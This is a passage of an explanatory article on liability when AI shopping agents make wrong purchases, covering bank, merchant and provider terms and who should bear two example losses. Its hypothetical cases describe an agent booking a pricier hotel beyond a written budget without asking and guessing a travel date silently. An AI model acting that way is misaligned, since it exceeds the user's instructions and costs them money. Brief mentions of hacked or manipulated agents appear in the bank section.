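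Under another section of the same act, two automated systems can form a binding contract without any human knowing about it. The drafters' comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. But the drafters also foresaw software that acts autonomously, and suggested that courts might then need to read the act differently. That suggestion is more than 25 years old and has become relevant to anyone who lets an agent shop.

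### What the companies say

#### Banks

Wells Fargo's terms have explicitly covered outside AI agents since 24 November 2026. The bank's summary says requests through such a tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you" (Wells Fargo, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). The full terms are firmer and deem an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you" without further checks, according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). The customer has to supervise the agent, revoke its access in time and keep proof of having done so. The bank doesn't screen an agent's activity, even when someone has fed the agent manipulated information.

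This change is smaller than it looks, because the previous version, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), already treated all actions by a customer's human delegate as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend." The new section extends much the same rule to software.

The terms also have limits. They apply "subject to applicable law," as Faisal notes, and US law doesn't let a bank contract out of Regulation E's protections for consumer accounts, so the terms can't make a payment authorised if the regulation treats it as unauthorised. They matter more where the regulation is unclear, as with manipulation, and for business accounts, which it doesn't cover. The terms also deal with access to online banking, but an agent that pays an airline with a card token never logs in to Wells Fargo. The previous version of the terms gave priority to the separate card agreement where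 the two conflicted.

Citi now makes customers responsible for whatever an agent with access to their account does, even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026) in the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. A month earlier, Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi didn't allow outside agents to log in at all. Bank of America was limiting their access until it had worked out who is liable. Banks also have a financial motive to keep agents out, since an agent could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

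California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). A customer whose bank refuses a claim should get the refusal in writing, because the terms may change.

#### Merchants

Merchants are preparing to contest chargebacks, which are card payments that the issuer takes back from the merchant after a dispute. On 25 November, Shopify began giving shops on its platform more evidence to use against chargebacks on agent orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Chargeflow advises merchants to prove consent separately for each order, with records of the permission the user gave, the basket they approved and the agent's identity.

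Such records can also help honest users if the airline sold something other than the approved basket. But if the agent filled the basket wrongly, the records support the airline. The couple's original request is then their only evidence of what they wanted, so they should save it first.

#### Agent providers and American Express

OpenAI's wallet terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve the usual card dispute rights, according to Wagman. Google holds users responsible for what its browser agent does. Neither position covers a purchase that the agent chose badly but the seller delivered correctly.

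American Express has promised the most. An executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company will credit the cardholder if the agent made an error and neither the cardholder nor the merchant did. The agent must have registered with American Express and sent it the customer's intent beforehand, so that the company can compare it with the purchase.

This protection may not be available yet. In November, Kiplinger described American Express as the only card provider offering it, but American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) says that it will apply "in the future" and that a list of registered agents is coming soon. The couple should check that their agent is on that list before relying on the guarantee.

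### Who should bear the loss

Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that the rules on agents' wrong purchases "are not fully formed yet." Wagman suggests deciding in advance who pays, for example by asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

We can apply that test to flights booked for the wrong weekend, using guessed numbers. Suppose agents get the date wrong on 1% of trips, with $590 at stake each time. The expected loss is $5.90 per trip. A program that compares the date in the request with the date in the basket might cost the provider five cents per booking and catch 80% of these errors, saving $4.72 per trip. If the couple check the booking themselves after purchase and catch the same share, they save the same amount but spend about $4 worth of their time. The bank can't make this check because it sees only a $590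 payment to an airline, without the travel date.

The case for charging the user anyway is that the user chose the agent, wrote the request and is the only one who knows what they wanted. People are already responsible when a human assistant buys the wrong thing on their behalf. If someone else always paid, users would have less reason to write clear requests, and a few would blame the agent after changing their minds about a trip. These are good reasons to require a written request as evidence, but weaker reasons to make users pay for every error, because the experiments on plans and approvals found that people miss many mistakes even when they try to catch them.

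A New York enforcement attorney would make AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney was speaking at a conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, and the bankers in the audience had reason to like that answer. It is still the most convincing one when instructions are clear, because the provider can correct a fault for every customer at once and spread the cost. In the example, about $6 per trip would cover the losses before overheads and false claims. Providers might respond by asking for approval more often or refusing to buy non-refundable tickets. That would be annoying but mostly sensible. The approach fails if the user runs a free open-source agent, because there may be no company to claim from.

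Merchants have a strong defence when they deliver what the agent ordered. If an airline had to refund every agent's mistake, people who book through agents would get flexible tickets at the non-refundable price, and other passengers would help pay for them. The defence is weaker if the airline ignored a signed limit, hid a fee or manipulated the agent. When a seat is cancelled seven weeks before departure, the airline can resell it, often at little cost. A longer cancellation window would then reduce the total loss, whereas the other proposals only decide who pays it. Agents might abuse the window by reserving seats on several flights and cancelling all but one, so an airline would have to limit its use.

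Banks can process refunds, but they are poorly placed to prevent an agent's mistakes because they may see what it spent without seeing what the user authorised, as the same panel discussed. That could change if they receive the user's limits with the payment. Wagman points out that when chip cards were introduced, the card industry made whichever party hadn't adopted the technology bear certain fraud losses. Under a similar rule, a bank or merchant that could have checked a user's signed limits but didn't would pay for purchases that broke them. This would encourage firms to adopt such checks, but it wouldn't settle who pays for a wrong purchase that fits the limits.

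#### The $51.50 overspend

Suppose the agent bought the flights first, then booked the hotel at its higher price without asking. The budget was in writing and checking the total against it is simple arithmetic, so the provider could have prevented this at almost no cost and should pay. But under current US rules, the couple would probably have to pay.

If the room is refundable, they should first look for another at $610 or less, then cancel the expensive one. If they keep it, they lose at most $51.50, and arguably less, because they might have agreed to the higher price if the agent had asked. They shouldn't spend long on a claim, because a one-in-four chance of success makes it worth about $13, or 26 minutes of their time at $30 an hour. American Banker's *Agentic AI will shake up charge-backs. What banks need to know* puts the bank's cost of handling a dispute at $9.08 or more, which is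 at least 18% of the amount in question. For losses this small, an automatic credit from the provider would be better than having someone decide who was at fault.

#### The wrong weekend

The loss here is up to $590, which is enough to argue about. If the couple wrote "5 March" and the agent bought 12 March without showing them the basket, the mistake is entirely the provider's. If they wrote "that weekend," they could have prevented the mistake by typing a date, but the agent could also have asked. A provider whose agent guesses without saying so should bear most of that loss, because otherwise it has little reason to make the agent ask.

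It is hardest to decide who should pay when the couple asked for 5 March, the approval screen showed 12 March and they tapped "approve." OpenAI's wallet makes this case likely. Legally, the couple have almost certainly authorised the payment, but the agent made the original mistake and the provider designed the screen on which they missed it. Splitting the loss, at $295 each, would give the couple a reason to read the screen and the provider a reason to make a wrong date easy to notice.
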